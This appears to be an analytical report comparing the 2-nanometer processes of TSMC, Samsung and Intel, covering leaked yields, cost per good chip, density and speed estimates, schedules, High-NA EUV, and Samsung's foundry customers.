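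TSMC's sales are better evidence of N2's yield than its own description of the yield as good. N2's revenue roughly tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would have been difficult with a badly failing process. TSMC has given equally few numbers for A14, its next full node. According to *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026), A14 is progressing faster than N2 was at the same stage. Intel's finance chief said of 14A, Intel's next node, that "we have not seen this performance since 22nm" (*Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*, Tom's Hardware). Both statements describe improvement without giving current yields.

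### Two years of conflicting leaks

Leaked yields for Samsung's 2-nanometer process show no consistent trend. In February 2025, TrendForce cited a Korean report that test production of the Exynos 2600 was yielding just over 30%. In April, Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' First 2nm Chip to Launch This November* reported that the chip's yield was approaching 50%. But in June, TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Exynos 2600 Reportedly Enters Prototype Mass Production, Targets 50% Yield* (2025) described a yield above 50% as still only a target.

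The reports for late 2025 are further apart. In November, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025) repeated Chosun Daily's estimate of 55–60%, while SamMobile mentioned another report from the same month that gave 37%. The Korea Economic Daily later put the yield for the second half of the year at 20%. At a 20% yield, Samsung would need about three times as many wafers as at 60% to make the same number of good chips.

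Some of the difference between reported yields may come from comparing different chips, test stages and measures. But later reports also consistently give lower yields than those published at the time. ChosunBiz reported in September 2026 that Samsung's yield was about 30% in mid-2025, reached the 50s in January 2026 and was around 55% in August. By that account, Samsung took until late summer 2026 to reach the yield that Chosun Daily had reported in November 2025. The current figure of "close to 60%" may also prove too high.

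The leaks about TSMC are no better. In early 2025, TechPowerUp reported a yield of about 60% from TSMC insiders and, soon afterwards, Taiwanese rumors of 70% to 80%. A year later, SamMobile (2026) gave 60% to 70%. Yields normally rise as a process matures, so a fall from the high 70s to the 60s is unlikely, and the sources were probably measuring different things. The figures have no common definition, so Samsung's 60% and TSMC's 60% to 70% are not good evidence that the two companies are nearly level.

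A yield figure means little without the chip's size and the test used, as an earlier dispute over Intel's 18A process shows. *Brief Intel 18A Yield Note*, by Irrational Analysis, described a rumor that 18A yielded 10%, which Intel's supporters answered by citing the company's defect density of 0.4 defects per cm². Under the Poisson model, both figures could be true, because at that density a 1 cm² chip yields 67% and a chip of about 5.8 cm² yields 10%. The post also distinguished functional yield from parametric yield, and that difference could produce a similar gap on a small chip.

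### Samsung's 3-nanometer node

Samsung's previous node shows why a process should not be judged by its starting date. Samsung began making gate-all-around (GAA) transistors in 2022, more than three years before TSMC. According to TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis*, Samsung's GAA chips before the Exynos 2600 were a bitcoin-mining chip, a processor for wearable devices and one phone processor, the Exynos 2500. All three are small compared with an accelerator, and the Exynos 2500 was late.

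Wccftech reported that the 3-nanometer yield never passed 30%, which kept customers away. If that figure is for chips of about 1 cm², the defect density was 1.2 per cm², about ten times that of a mature process. At that density, one 8 cm² chip in 15,000 would have worked, or roughly one for every 240 wafers.

Samsung lost orders from large chip designers. TweakTown's *TSMC wins Google and Qualcomm 3nm orders away from Samsung Foundry* relayed a Korean report that blamed both yield and power efficiency, and SamMobile put the lost business in the billions of dollars. Samsung's capacity expansion then suffered too. According to Tom's Hardware, construction of its plant in Taylor, Texas, stalled in 2024 and 2025, when reports cited a lack of committed customers and poor yields on the node planned for it.

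Low yields and a shortage of customers reinforce each other, because engineers find defects by running wafers and studying the failures. A foundry with few orders runs fewer wafers, learns more slowly and has less to show the next customer. Besides its low yields, Samsung had a reputation for chips that used too much power, and TSMC was offering a familiar FinFET process at the same node, so customers had little reason to risk choosing Samsung.

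Early yields at 2 nanometers don't give much support to Samsung's defenders, who argue that these years of work on GAA prepared it for later nodes. Industry sources told Chosun Daily that Samsung had worked through the difficulties of GAA while TSMC was only starting. But Samsung's test production began at about 30%, roughly where its 3-nanometer node had ended, even though SF2 uses its third generation of GAA. Wccftech reported that TSMC reached 60% in trial production with its first generation. The figures are leaks, but a gap that large is hard to reconcile with a large Samsung advantage.

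Samsung's yield has kept rising since then. If the 30% and 60% figures are for similar chips of about 1 cm², its defect density has fallen from 1.2 to 0.5 defects per cm². Samsung also sells the Galaxy S26 and S26+ with a 2-nanometer processor in most of the phones' markets. Intel's yields were low and unpredictable when Tan arrived in early 2025, but it now ships laptop and server processors made on 18A. Neither company looks likely to repeat the 3-nanometer failure in full, which is the best evidence in the yield data against TSMC becoming the sole producer.

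Customers do not yet treat Samsung's yield problem as solved. *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* (Wang, 2026) reported that yield and price were still unresolved in the two companies' talks in September 2026. On December 2, the headline of *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) still made yield the condition for Samsung to benefit from TSMC's shortage. Samsung makes the Exynos 2600 in Hwaseong, South Korea, and must achieve good yields again at its new plant in Taylor. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) argued that Samsung's comeback depends on competitive yields there.

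### What a good chip costs

A customer that buys whole wafers pays for the dead chips too. The cost of each good chip is the price of the wafer divided by the number of good chips on it:

cost per good chip = wafer price / (chips per wafer × yield)

If two foundries fit the same number of chips on a wafer, the one with the lower yield matches the other's cost only at a discount of

1 − (its yield / the other's yield)

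TSMC's 2-nanometer wafers cost about $30,000 each, according to 鲍. TrendForce relayed a report that Samsung had cut its price to $20,000, a discount of one third. Neither company publishes its prices. The table combines these prices with a reported yield of 60% for Samsung and an assumed yield of 80% for TSMC, both for 1 cm² chips. The Poisson model gives the yields for 8 cm² chips. A standard wafer holds about 640 chips of 1 cm² or 64 of 8 cm².

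| Product | Yield, TSMC | Yield, Samsung | Cost, TSMC | Cost, Samsung | Discount Samsung needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² chip | 80% | 60% | $59 | $52 | 25% |
| Eight tested 1 cm² chiplets | 80% each | 60% each | $470 | $420 | 25% |
| 8 cm² chip, three quarters repairable | 64% | 36% | $730 | $870 | 44% |
| 8 cm² chip, no spare circuits | 17% | 1.7% | $2,800 | $18,600 | 90% |

With a one-third discount, Samsung would be cheaper than TSMC for small chips and for chiplets before packaging. It would be about 19% more expensive for a large chip with good repair circuits, and no plausible discount would make up for its low yield on a large chip without them. Samsung can therefore compete seriously for phone processor orders and still lose most accelerator orders on cost.

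The discount Samsung needs depends heavily on TSMC's yield, which is undisclosed. If TSMC's yield for 1 cm² chips is 65%, Samsung needs a discount of only 8% on small chips. If TSMC yields 90% and Samsung 55%, Samsung needs a 39% discount, and its reported price is not low enough even for phone chips. The calculation leaves out the cost of redesigning a chip for another foundry and, for data centers, the cost of electricity for a chip that uses more power.

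A discount also lasts only as long as the foundry is willing to pay for it. According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung has been able to absorb the cost of its low yields because its foundry is in the same division as its very profitable memory business.

Low yields reduce supply as well as raising costs. In the example with repair circuits, 1,000 TSMC wafers would provide about 41,000 large chips and 1,000 Samsung wafers about 23,000. But a buyer who cannot get more wafers from TSMC has to choose between Samsung's $870 chip and no chip. The Samsung chip is still a good purchase if an extra accelerator is worth far more to that buyer than the silicon in it costs. During a shortage, a rival can therefore be useful to AI companies at a lower yield than it would need to beat TSMC on price.

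## What technical comparisons and schedules show

TSMC's technical lead at 2 nanometers is smaller than its lead in sales. Its N2 process probably fits the most transistors into a given area, but Intel's 18A is probably faster and already has backside power delivery, which N2 lacks. Samsung's SF2 seems to trail N2 in both density and speed. TSMC has kept to its schedule better than Intel. Intel dropped one of the five nodes it promised in 2021 and delivered two others late, while Samsung has postponed its next node by two years.

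### Gains over each maker's previous node

Chipmakers usually compare a new process with their own previous one. TSMC presented its N2 process in December 2024 at IEDM, a leading conference on transistor research. According to the abstract on TSMC's *Logic* research page, N2 is 15% faster or uses 30% less power than the company's 3-nanometer node, with more than 1.15 times the density. Intel (2026) reports larger gains for 18A over Intel 3, its previous node. 18A is 18% faster at the same power, or uses 38% less power at the same speed, with 1.3 times the density.

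Intel's larger percentage gains do not show that 18A is ahead of N2, because Intel compares 18A with Intel 3, while TSMC compares N2 with its own 3-nanometer process. 18A and N2 would use the same power if Intel 3 needed 13% more than TSMC's 3-nanometer process for the same work, and N2 would use less if Intel 3 needed 25% more.

The gain also depends on the test. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*, 18A's speed advantage is 18% at 0.75 volts and 25% at 1.1 volts. A chart in Futurum Group's *How Intel 18A-P Transistor Breakthroughs Shape CPU Design for Diamond Rapids* (2026) gives 15% for the same step.

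Intel has published more measurements than TSMC. Its best evidence is from production chips, where 18A processor cores ran about 30% faster than FinFET cores at roughly 0.5 volts. TSMC published its N2 figures about a year before volume production. In *IEDM 2025*, a review for the research firm TechInsights, Jones (2025) complained that TSMC's paper gave no wire spacings or memory cell sizes and that its graphs had no real units.

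Jones also measured the bars on a graph that TSMC left out of the final paper. They showed a 55% improvement in power efficiency from 3 to 2 nanometers, compared with the 30% TSMC had announced. Part of the difference may come from how the figures were calculated, since a chip that uses 30% less power does 43% more work per unit of energy, but that doesn't explain all of it.

For Samsung, Jones used the company's announced 25% improvement in power over its 3-nanometer node. He thought Samsung had nearly caught up with TSMC on power at 3 nanometers, when Samsung had gate-all-around transistors and TSMC did not. He expected TSMC's N2 to widen the gap again. Engineers have since taken apart the first SF2 phone chip, the Exynos 2600. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026) describes SF2 as more an evolution of Samsung's previous process than a step change.

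### Comparing the three directly

TechInsights has also estimated how the three processes compare in density and speed. *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*, from Tom's Hardware, reports the density estimates. *Intel's 18A Node Outperforms TSMC N2 and Samsung SF2*, by AleksandarK, reports the speed scores secondhand, from Taiwanese media. All of these estimates predate volume production.

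| TechInsights estimate | TSMC N2 | Intel 18A | Samsung SF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million transistors per mm², densest logic cells | 313 | 238 | 231 |
| Speed score | 2.27 | 2.53 | 2.19 |

The speed scores are the weaker of the two. Jones started with an Apple phone processor that Samsung and TSMC had both made a decade earlier, with both versions running equally fast. He then applied every speed gain the two companies had announced since. To include Intel, he compared one of its 10-nanometer processors with AMD processors made by TSMC, and again applied the announced gains.

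Small exaggerations compound in this method. Intel's 11% lead over TSMC would disappear if Intel had overstated its gains by 3% at each of the four steps from that processor to 18A. Jones checked the estimates against real chips at several nodes along the way and found them consistent, but Tom's Hardware called the method debatable.

The density figures cover only the most compact logic cells, and most fast processors mix these with larger, faster ones. Later estimates for 18A are also lower. SemiAnalysis counted 113.4 million transistors per mm² on the newest process of China's SMIC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, this is 38% below 18A's densest cells, which implies about 183 million for 18A. PC Gamer's *Samsung's next gen 2nm node is in mass production* gave a consensus figure of about 185 million, which puts 18A last, behind SF2. Analysts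 may count transistors differently, so the 183 million for Intel should not be compared directly with the 313 million for TSMC. N2 is probably the densest process, but the order of 18A and SF2 is uncertain.

The same teardown shows that ranking processes by a single dimension can mislead. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) found that the tightest wires on SMIC's chip repeat every 32.5 nanometers, while those on Intel's Panther Lake repeat every 36. By that measure, SMIC's 7-nanometer process, which doesn't use EUV machines, beats 18A. Intel could use looser wiring because it had moved the power lines to the other side of the wafer.

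Memory cells allow a fairer comparison. Processors contain large blocks of SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the logic, and every manufacturer's SRAM cell stores one bit. *A 0.021µm2 High-Density SRAM* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel's cell on 18A measures 0.021 µm².

N2's cell size is in dispute. van Gerven (2025), in *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements*, gave 0.0175 µm², which would make it 17% smaller than Intel's. But LaPedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reported 0.021 µm² from TSMC's presentation at ISSCC, a chip design conference, along with a density of 38.1 million bits per mm². Multiplying cell size by density gives the share of the memory block that the cells fill:

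38.1 million × 0.021 µm² ≈ 0.80 mm², or 80%

38.1 million × 0.0175 µm² ≈ 0.67 mm², or 67%

LaPedus wrote that TSMC had minimized the circuitry around the memory cells, which is consistent with the cells filling a higher share of the block. The smaller cell size may be an estimate that assumed the older amount of surrounding circuitry, since Jones found that cells filled about 67% of the block at TSMC's 7-nanometer node. PhoneArena's *Intel and TSMC's latest advanced nodes compete* relayed an analyst's figure of 38.1 megabits per square millimeter for Intel's 18A too. Intel and TSMC are therefore probably level on memory density.

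### Backside power

Intel is clearly ahead in bringing backside power delivery to market. TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) confirmed that a processor already on sale has gate-all-around transistors and power lines on its underside. By Intel's measurements, backside power delivery cut the worst dips in supply voltage to about a tenth of their size on Intel 3, which allowed clock speeds 5% to 6% higher. It also made blocks of logic 6% to 11% smaller. Heat is a drawback, but Intel says its improved 18A-P version lowers resistance to heat flow by 20% to 40%.

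TSMC will introduce backside power with its A16 process. A figure from TSMC's paper, released by the VLSI Symposium (2026), shows a faster processor core and up to 10% higher density than N2P, the improved version of N2. TSMC projects 8% to 10% more speed or 15% to 20% less power, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. A16 connects the power lines directly to the transistors, which Jones expected to allow smaller cells than Intel's design. Intel's lead may therefore last only until A16 chips arrive.

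Jones had heard that data center chip designers want backside power, while phone chip designers consider it too expensive, so Intel's head start matters most for the kind of chip AI companies buy.

### Promised and actual dates

In 2021 Intel promised five nodes in four years, including 20A in 2024 and 18A in early 2025, according to a Converge Digest report from the time. The table compares that plan with what happened and adds the dates Samsung and TSMC gave for their own nodes. It measures delays from the end of the promised period.

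| Maker and node | Promised | Actual | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | 2021 | 2021 | None |
| Intel 4 | Products in 2023 | 2023 | None |
| Intel 3 | Second half of 2023 | Mid-2024 | About 6 months |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | No volume production | Dropped |
| Intel 18A | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | About 8 months |
| Samsung 3-nanometer | First half of 2022 | June 2022 | None |
| Samsung 2-nanometer | 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | None |
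| TSMC N3 | Second half of 2022 | Late 2022 | None |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | None |

Intel's four completed nodes were three to four months late on average. The average excludes 20A, which was to introduce both gate-all-around transistors and backside power. Intel never brought 20A to volume production.

Even so, Intel's recent record is much better than its earlier one. Futurum Group dates Intel's 14-nanometer node to 2014 and its 10-nanometer node to 2019. After 2021, Intel brought three new nodes to market in about four years, and the last of them combined two major changes. Harold reported in *Panther Lake lands on 18A* that the first 18A processors would ship in late 2025 and become widely available in January 2026.

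Samsung's perfect score means little, because its 3-nanometer node also started on time but won few customers. Product launches are harder to declare early than production. TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 Brings 2nm to Smartphones* credits Samsung with the first 2-nanometer phone chip on the market. Apple released its first 2-nanometer chip, the M6, in August 2026 and its A20 Pro phone processor in September, according to MacTech's *Apple's A20 Pro is rumored to use TSMC's base N2 process* (2026). But launch dates also depend on customers' schedules, and Apple usually presents new phones in September whether or not TSMC could have delivered the chips sooner.

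TSMC met its date for N2 partly by postponing backside power. *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* (Shilov, 2022) described backside power as part of the N2 platform when TSMC announced the node. TSMC later removed it from N2P and made it a feature of A16, as AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* explained. Customers got the new transistor on time, but those who wanted backside power had to wait at least another year. Intel took the risk of introducing a new transistor and backside power together in 18A.

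### The next nodes

All three companies plan another full node before 2030, and TSMC plans A16 in between.

| Node | Planned volume production | Compared with earlier plans |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC A16 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Within the earlier target of the second half of 2026 |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | On schedule, according to TSMC |
| Intel 14A | 2028 | One year earlier |
| Samsung 1.4-nanometer | 2029 | Two years later |

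The date for A16 comes from Wccftech's *TSMC A16 Node Promises Speed Boost*. Digital Citizen expects the first A16 products in 2027 or 2028 (*TSMC’s A16 node brings backside power to its Angstrom era chips*). TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts on an October 2026 earnings call that risk production of A14 would begin in 2027. He also said that more customers were helping to develop A14 than had helped with N2 at the same stage, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*.

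Samsung once hoped to be first to the 1.4-nanometer generation. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* gave Samsung's target as 2027, but the site has since reported a delay to 2029. If TSMC keeps to its schedule, Samsung will spend about a year competing against A14 with improved versions of its 2-nanometer process. Accelerator buyers often use a node behind the newest, so this would not exclude Samsung from the AI market, but it would make the most demanding designs harder to win.

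Forecasts for Intel's 14A differ by at least two years. The July 10, 2026 headline *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030* (Chang, 2026) summed up the view of DIGITIMES analyst Luke Lin, who drew on a US brokerage's report and argued that market expectations had run ahead of actual progress in adding capacity. Less than two weeks later, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said Intel had decided to "fully commit to high volume ramp in 2028" (Mujtaba, 2026, *Intel 14A Enters High-Volume Production In 2028*). Risk production for Intel's own products is due in the second half of 2027.

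Tan's commitment is somewhat credible because Intel had earlier warned that 14A depended on finding customers. But it is still a plan, and Intel has an incentive to sound confident while it seeks those customers. If 14A were as late as 18A, it would arrive by about the summer of 2029, so a date beyond 2030 would require a much longer delay. The two forecasts may also refer to different things, since Intel could start ramping up production of its own chips in 2028 and still lack enough capacity for large outside orders until after 2030.

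### The dispute over High-NA EUV

Intel and TSMC disagree about when to start using ASML's newest lithography machines, known as High-NA, in production. Intel's roadmap, which Mujtaba reproduced, presents 14A as the industry's first process to use them. TSMC plans to wait until 2030, so its A14 process will start production without them.

NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is approximately

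line width = k × wavelength / NA

where k is a number that depends on the fab's process. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Existing machines have an NA of 0.33 and High-NA machines 0.55, so with k at 0.32 the narrowest line shrinks from about 13 nanometers to 8.

A fab can also print fine patterns on the older machines by splitting each one across several exposures. But every extra exposure needs its own mask and more processing, which raises costs and creates more opportunities for defects. Advocates of adopting High-NA early argue that a single exposure can replace several, and that the first company to use the machines will learn to use them effectively before its rivals do. Intel similarly reports that the simpler patterns allowed by backside power on 18A required up to 44% fewer masks and 42% fewer process steps at two of the lowest wiring layers.

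Intel was late to adopt EUV. Its first EUV products, made on Intel 4, arrived about four years after TSMC's first EUV chips.

In October 2026, an analyst suggested that TSMC was falling behind on High-NA. Wei denied that adopting it later would be a disadvantage, arguing that by 2030 the technology will be mature and its cost suitable for volume production. TSMC can buy the same machines then, after Intel and ASML have dealt with many of the early problems.

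Caution is also warranted for AI chips because a High-NA machine exposes only half the usual area at a time, about 4.3 cm². For an 8 cm² accelerator, the fab would have to join two exposures almost perfectly, or the designer would have to divide the chip into chiplets. TSMC plans to move to 12-inch masks in 2031, which could restore the full exposure area.

The competition between 14A and A14 from 2028 should be a good test. Intel's case would look right if 14A matched A14's density and its simpler printing made each good chip cheaper to produce. Delays or low yields at A14 caused by the extra exposures would also support Intel's case. Wei's case would look right if A14 arrived on time with equal density and a lower cost per chip, or if trouble with the new machines delayed 14A. Launching 14A on time would not prove Intel right, because the process could still be too expensive to sell at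 a profit. Even if A14 did better than 14A, waiting until 2030 could still hurt TSMC at the following node, when finer patterns would need more exposures.

### Performance, volume and cost

The technical evidence makes parity with TSMC plausible, especially for Intel, whose 18A process has comparable memory density and introduced backside power earlier. Customers choosing a foundry also need to know how many chips they can get and at what price. They can't learn this from conference papers or from teardowns such as those by TechInsights, which can establish how Intel built a processor by examining a single one bought in a shop.

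*Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reported that Intel could not make enough processors in the third quarter of 2026 to meet demand for its own products. Not all of those processors use 18A, but an outside customer would still have to compete with Intel's product divisions for 18A wafers. TSMC also has shortages, with waits of more than a year according to TechInsights, but TSMC expects to more than double the annual capacity of its N2 family in 2027.

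Costs are also hard to judge from outside. The headline *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests rapid progress at Intel, but a customer cannot work out the price of a wafer from a percentage cut. Even TSMC's widely reported price of $30,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer is uncertain. Jones expected large customers to pay less, and recalled that buyers had predicted a price of $20,000 to $25,000 for 3-nanometer wafers, but the volume price turned out to be thousands of dollars below $20,000.

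## Samsung's orders

Samsung has one large 2-nanometer contract with a known outside customer, the carmaker Tesla, and volume production is not due until 2027. Samsung says it has also signed a large cloud company and an AI customer, but it has not named either. Google, Amazon, AMD and most of the other well-known companies named in press reports were still in talks in late 2026. Samsung's prospects are much better than in 2024, when work on its Texas plant stalled because it lacked customers, but they depend mostly on chips planned for 2027 and 2028.

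### Ranking commercial evidence

News of an order is stronger evidence when the customer would lose more by backing out. The table ranks eight kinds of news from weakest to strongest, and the same ranking can be used for Intel.

| Rank | Evidence | What the customer has put at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported talks | Some managers' time |
| 2 | Evaluation | Engineers' time spent studying the process |
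| 3 | Test chip | A small trial design and a few wafers |
| 4 | Tape-out | Most of the design work for a real product |
| 5 | Signed contract | A promise to buy, often with conditions |
| 6 | Prepayment | Cash |
| 7 | Volume shipment | A product that depends on the foundry |
| 8 | Repeat order | A further product, ordered after seeing the results |

A contract often comes before the tape-out, so the ranking doesn't follow the order of events. The two are also hard to rank against each other, because a company that tapes out has already spent money, while one that signs a contract has only promised to, and outsiders rarely see the cancellation terms. A memorandum of understanding counts as talks, since it normally doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything.

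News of a contract is also more credible from executives speaking to investors than from unnamed insiders, because executives can get into legal trouble for exaggerating, while insiders risk little. An order from another part of Samsung is weaker evidence than its rank suggests, because the buyer may have chosen Samsung for reasons other than quality.

### Tesla's AI5 and AI6

Tesla's $16.5 billion contract, signed in July 2025, runs through 2033 and covers AI6, a future processor that Samsung will make in Taylor, Texas. Samsung (2025) reported record orders for the quarter in which Tesla signed, and Financial News' *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics* (2025) quoted the company as crediting large 2-nanometer orders. The record may be due more to Tesla than to a general return of customers.

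If deliveries begin in late 2027 and continue evenly through 2033, the contract will bring in about $2.6 billion a year, a fifth of what Samsung's foundry earns now.

Tesla has ordered AI5, the predecessor to AI6, from both Samsung and TSMC for use in cars and robots. In April 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the design had gone to both foundries, though Samsung still had to adapt it to its own process. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that a Samsung engineer announced Samsung's tape-out on LinkedIn in July and deleted the post after news reports. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC's version had taped out several months earlier.

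The engineer's post also said that the chip used Samsung's latest 2-nanometer process. TrendForce's *Samsung 3Q Profit Hits 3-Year High on Memory, Foundry* (2025) had reported the same claim nine months earlier, but some observers still expected Samsung to reserve that process for AI6. Musk had posted a photo of an AI5 prototype with a mark indicating that it was made in Korea in late March 2026. The mark doesn't identify the process, so it doesn't prove that a 2-nanometer version was working by then.

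Musk told analysts in July that AI5 would reach high-volume production around the middle of 2027 (황, 2026, *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*). AI6 has reportedly slipped by about six months, to late 2027, because an engineering run on Samsung's 2-nanometer line was delayed. Samsung would have to start producing two demanding chips in a new plant within roughly half a year of each other, and trouble with AI5 could easily delay AI6.

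Samsung has a signed contract for Tesla's AI6 chip, and the AI5 chip has taped out. The orders are partly repeat business, since Tesla had worked with both Samsung and TSMC for several years, according to TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026). But Tesla has not yet seen how Samsung performs in volume production at 2 nanometers.

### What the second version costs

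Musk said the two foundries' versions of AI5 would differ slightly because "they translate designs to physical form differently". A chip's logical design describes what its circuits compute, and Tesla can give the same one to both foundries. The physical design fixes the position of every transistor and wire, and it must follow the rules of the foundry that will make the chip. Tesla therefore needs a separate physical design, set of masks, round of prototypes and qualification program for each foundry. It must also make the two versions behave alike, which may mean running the better one below its limits.

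Most of this cost is fixed, so it matters less for a chip that sells in large numbers. If the second version cost, hypothetically, an extra $300 million, that would add $30 per chip over 10 million chips but $600 per chip over 500,000. AI5 is a good candidate for two foundries because Musk expects it to be among the most-produced AI chips ever.

A data center accelerator can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so its maker could absorb even the $600. Delay is a bigger problem. Samsung's AI5 taped out about three months after Musk's April announcement. A carmaker that will use a chip for years can tolerate that delay, but an accelerator maker that replaces its main product every year would lose a quarter of the chip's time as its newest product.

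Samsung may be shorter of skilled engineers than of money. *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung was considering outsourcing physical design work on a Google chip because 2-nanometer projects had stretched its own staff. Even with enough factory space, Samsung could find it hard to take on many second-source projects at once.

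If both versions of AI5 ship in volume, Tesla will have a second source and can move orders between TSMC and Samsung. That would be some evidence against TSMC being the sole practical supplier for AI accelerators, but not conclusive evidence, because AI5 is mainly for cars and robots. However, 金融界's *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026) reported that Tesla also wants it for AI data centers.

### The other customers

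The table places each reported customer on the ranking by the latest evidence.

| Customer | Product | Process | Date of evidence | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung itself | Exynos 2600 and a new mobile chip | 2-nanometer | October 2026 | Volume shipment, with another product planned |
| Tesla | AI6 | 2-nanometer | July 2025 | Signed contract |
| Tesla | AI5 | 2-nanometer | July 2026 | Tape-out |
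| Unnamed cloud company and AI customer | Undisclosed | 2-nanometer | July 2026 | Signed contracts, according to Samsung |
| Nvidia | Groq 3 LPU | 4-nanometer | June 2026 | Announced order, roughly a signed contract |
| Broadcom | Wireless and other chips | 2-nanometer and below | July 2026 | Talks, with a memorandum |
| Qualcomm | Phone processor | 2-nanometer | September 2026 | Talks |
| Google | Part of a TPU; Axion 3 server processor | 2-nanometer | June to December 2026 | Talks |
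| Amazon | Graviton 6 server processor | 2-nanometer | December 2026 | Talks |
| AMD | Server processors | 2-nanometer | December 2026 | Talks |

Samsung's own Exynos phone processor is the furthest along. In May, S&P Global (2026) noted plans for a second-generation 2-nanometer mobile chip in the second half of 2026, and in October Samsung scheduled it for the fourth quarter. Samsung didn't name the chip, but it is probably the next Exynos. Because Samsung is its own customer here, the orders show mainly that the process works well enough for its own phones. Orders for two generations in a row from a satisfied outside customer would be much stronger evidence. The 2-nanometer chips that Samsung is known to be producing already for outside customers are small bitcoin-mining chips.

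The two unnamed customers may matter more than most of the named ones. On its July earnings call, Samsung told analysts that it had won 2-nanometer contracts from a large cloud company and a customer in AI and high-performance computing, and that design work had begun, according to 凤凰网. Samsung also expected to win more than twice as many 2-nanometer projects in 2026 as in 2025. But the number of projects doesn't indicate how many wafers are involved, and neither customer has confirmed a deal.

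Samsung (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with Broadcom, which designs networking chips and custom AI accelerators, and estimated its value at more than $200 billion through 2030, covering both memory and foundry work. Fortune (2026) overstated the agreement in July when it reported that Samsung had won a contract worth that much to make Broadcom's chips. The Korean newspaper report by 조 (2026), *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력*, more accurately described talks toward contracts. Five days after the announcement, Samsung told analysts that it was still discussing various projects with Broadcom.

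Over five years, $200 billion is $40 billion a year, about three times what Samsung's whole foundry earns, so most of the money is probably for memory. Wireless chips are the only foundry product line Samsung named, although it expects the work to extend to advanced packaging for AI and networking chips.

AMD signed a similar memorandum in March. Reuters' *Samsung Elec and AMD sign MoU on AI memory, explore foundry partnership* (2026) reported that it concerned memory and that the companies would only discuss foundry work. By June, TechSpot had relayed a rumor that Samsung had secured contracts for AMD's future Epyc server processors. But the headline of Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks with AMD for 2028 CPU Production* mentioned only talks, and on December 4 EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026) reported that the two companies were still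 discussing orders.

The evidence about Qualcomm is also mixed. TechSpot, citing Nikkei Asia, said Qualcomm had signed new contracts with both Samsung and TSMC. But DIGITIMES reported in September that price and yield were unresolved in Qualcomm's 2-nanometer talks with Samsung. The contracts may be for other processes.

Google's talks concern only part of its next AI accelerator. 박's *TSMC만으론 부족했나…구글, 삼성전자 2나노 검토說* (2026) relayed a report that Samsung might make the input/output die, a chiplet that moves data in and out of the processor, for a TPU code-named Icefish. TSMC would keep the core that does the computing, according to TechNews' *消息指台積電持續生產 Google TPU 邏輯核心，三星 2 奈米則代工元件* (2026). Samsung is also competing to make server processors for Google and Amazon, but TecStudio's *Samsung pode fabricar CPUs de 2 nm para Amazon e Google* (2026) forecast no volume orders before 2028. On December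 2, Lee said Google and Amazon were still considering Samsung.

Press reports have also linked several smaller or newer chip buyers to Samsung, including the Chinese carmaker BYD, the brain-implant company Neuralink and the AI company Anthropic. Those reports describe little more than talks. TechSpot's account of Nikkei's customer list does not mention Arm, which licenses processor designs to much of the industry, so Arm is not in the table.

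No named customer has ordered the main computing chip of a data center accelerator from Samsung at 2 nanometers, though one of the unnamed contracts could be for such a chip. The reported orders are for phones, cars, server processors and supporting chiplets. Server processor orders would still help AI companies indirectly, because each wafer that Amazon or AMD moves to Samsung frees one at TSMC for another customer.

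### Work at 4 nanometers and for memory

Much of Samsung's recent foundry growth comes from its 4-nanometer process, which uses FinFETs rather than gate-all-around transistors. TechSpot lists Groq's LP30, apparently the chip Nvidia sells as the Groq 3 LPU, as a 4-nanometer product. In October Samsung said it would begin volume production of a 4-nanometer AI processor before the end of the year for a large customer it didn't name (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*).

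Samsung also gets 4-nanometer orders from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack of HBM4 sits on a base die, a logic chip that controls the memory and connects it to the processor. Samsung attributed part of its third-quarter improvement to sales of these dies. Part of this demand comes from Samsung itself, as with the Exynos.

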